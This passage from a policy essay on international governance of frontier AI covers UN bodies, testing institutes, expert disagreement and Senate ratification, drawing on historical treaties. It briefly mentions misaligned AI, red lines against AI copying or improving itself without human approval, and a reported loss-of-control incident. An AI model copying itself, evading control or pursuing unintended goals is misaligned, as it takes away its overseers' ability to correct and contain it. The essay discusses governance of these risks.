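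No government has announced an equivalent of Welles's subcommittee for limits on frontier AI. In the United States, Trump's June 2026 order on early access to new models gave the lead to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the agency that protects critical infrastructure, according to Tanner and colleagues. It reduced the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the government's AI testing centre, to a consultative role. The order gives none of these agencies the job of writing an international agreement. The Treasury also leads the talks with China, as Morgenthau's Treasury came to lead on postwar monetary planning, but Bessent has not said that he has asked anyone to draft a plan, as Morgenthau asked White to do.

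### The United Nations panel and dialogue

The United Nations has created the bodies with the clearest official standing. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all five UN regions and is co-chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist. They presented its first report in Geneva in July 2026 at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the first AI forum to bring all 193 member states together with companies, researchers and campaigners. The report covers seven fields, from the science of AI to human rights. It warns that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle is doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lag behind. It also warns that evidence clear enough to act on may arrive too late.

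The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicise the panel's evidence. That protects the panel's credibility with governments that disagree, but leaves the drafting to someone else. The panel could still define terms a treaty would need without choosing between policies, as the nuclear specialists did in 1985. It also plans a brief on how well existing governance instruments work, which would help drafters directly.

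The panel's mandate lasts only three years, and the General Assembly has scheduled only one more session of the dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first session, where a White House adviser stressed AI adoption and economic growth. Tanner and colleagues report that at a private meeting of specialists later in July, some called the dialogue a promising start and others found it abstract. Participants doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much in September unless the United States and China agreed on specific issues. One suggested that the United Nations should coordinate other institutions instead of building new ones.

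### Testing institutes and smaller states

Government testing institutes know more about actual models than the United Nations does. In May 2026 the American centre agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, after earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. In July the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, invited organisations around the world to pool their testing resources. Staff on both sides could compare test methods, or agree on which results should prompt a warning, without revealing much about any model. They would need their governments' permission, and China was not a founding member of the international network that such institutes formed in 2024.

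Smaller states can write a text when the large ones won't. Ireland proposed in 1958 that states should stop nuclear weapons from spreading. The General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution in 1961, and seven years later the superpowers turned the idea into the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons altogether, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. The great powers took up the proposal that mainly limited other states. A group of smaller states would probably do better with a text on warnings, or on keeping dangerous models away from criminals, than with one capping training.

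### What AI experts agree on

AI specialists agree less than the economists of 1944 did. Scher and colleagues write of a broad consensus that catastrophe from misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend) is a significant threat. They also cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading conferences, in which 38 per cent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 per cent or more if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Most gave a lower figure. Supporters of a halt reply that a one in ten chance would be intolerable in any other industry, so the minority's estimate need only be plausible to justify a halt. Governments already act on such reasoning for nuclear reactors, but they have long records of reactors to base it on.

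Soon after the United Nations set up its first advisory body on AI in 2023, Nabil argued in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* that this disagreement would hamper any global agency. He wrote that the United States, Russia and China can agree that the spread of nuclear weapons is bad, but that specialists still dispute whether long-term AI risks exist. He recommended voluntary frameworks and work on narrower problems. His argument applies more strongly to a body that would have to rank AI's dangers than to a rule on reporting accidents.

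There is some agreement across the US-China divide. In March 2024, Bengio, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and others met in Beijing and endorsed a list of red lines, including that no AI system should help people build weapons of mass destruction, or copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Specialists at the July meeting that Tanner and colleagues describe noted that the categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk from international safety reports now appear in Chinese AI law. They disagreed about whether Chinese officials would take catastrophic risk seriously without evidence of human-level AI.

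The economists' agreement mattered because governments had put them in charge of the negotiations. The scientists who met in Beijing signed as individuals, and researchers who doubt the danger had no reason to attend. Shared vocabulary in official documents is a better sign that an agreement is possible, because the officials who write regulations would have to write the agreement too.

### Congress

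A treaty would need 67 votes if every senator voted, and nothing has directly tested how many would support one. In July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That September Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed compulsory federal testing of the most advanced systems. These actions suggest that some members of both parties want rules at home, but they give little evidence of whether senators would accept foreign inspectors or a limit that China helped set.

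State governments have moved further. A California law requires large developers to report four kinds of serious incidents, and officials in California and New York have coordinated their definitions, according to Tanner and colleagues. The American side of the incident channel could borrow from this work, but it would have to widen the definitions, because California counts a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, and the July intrusion at Hugging Face did neither.

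How much consent an agreement needs depends on its contents. A president can exchange warnings with Beijing on his own authority. Congress approved the Bretton Woods agreements through an ordinary law, by simple majorities, and the tariff agreement rested on an existing law. Compulsory inspection of private data centres would almost certainly need new legislation, whatever form the agreement took.

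The closest precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues used as a model for their surprise inspections. It opened American chemical plants to foreign inspectors, and the main industry association supported it after helping to work out the inspection rules. The Senate still took more than four years after the signing to approve it, voting 74 to 26 in April 1997 with 28 conditions. Bob Dole, the 1996 Republican presidential candidate, endorsed it the day before the vote. The 1998 law implementing it lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. No member country has ever requested a surprise inspection of another.

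AI companies could give similar help with inspection rules that protect their secrets, and several of their leaders have called for outside evaluators. But in the 1990s the White House urged the Senate to accept the convention, as Roosevelt and Truman had done with the Charter. Trump opposes global rules, so a draft would now need support in Congress before it had any from the president. Members could start as Fulbright and Connally did in 1943, with a nonbinding resolution endorsing the aim.
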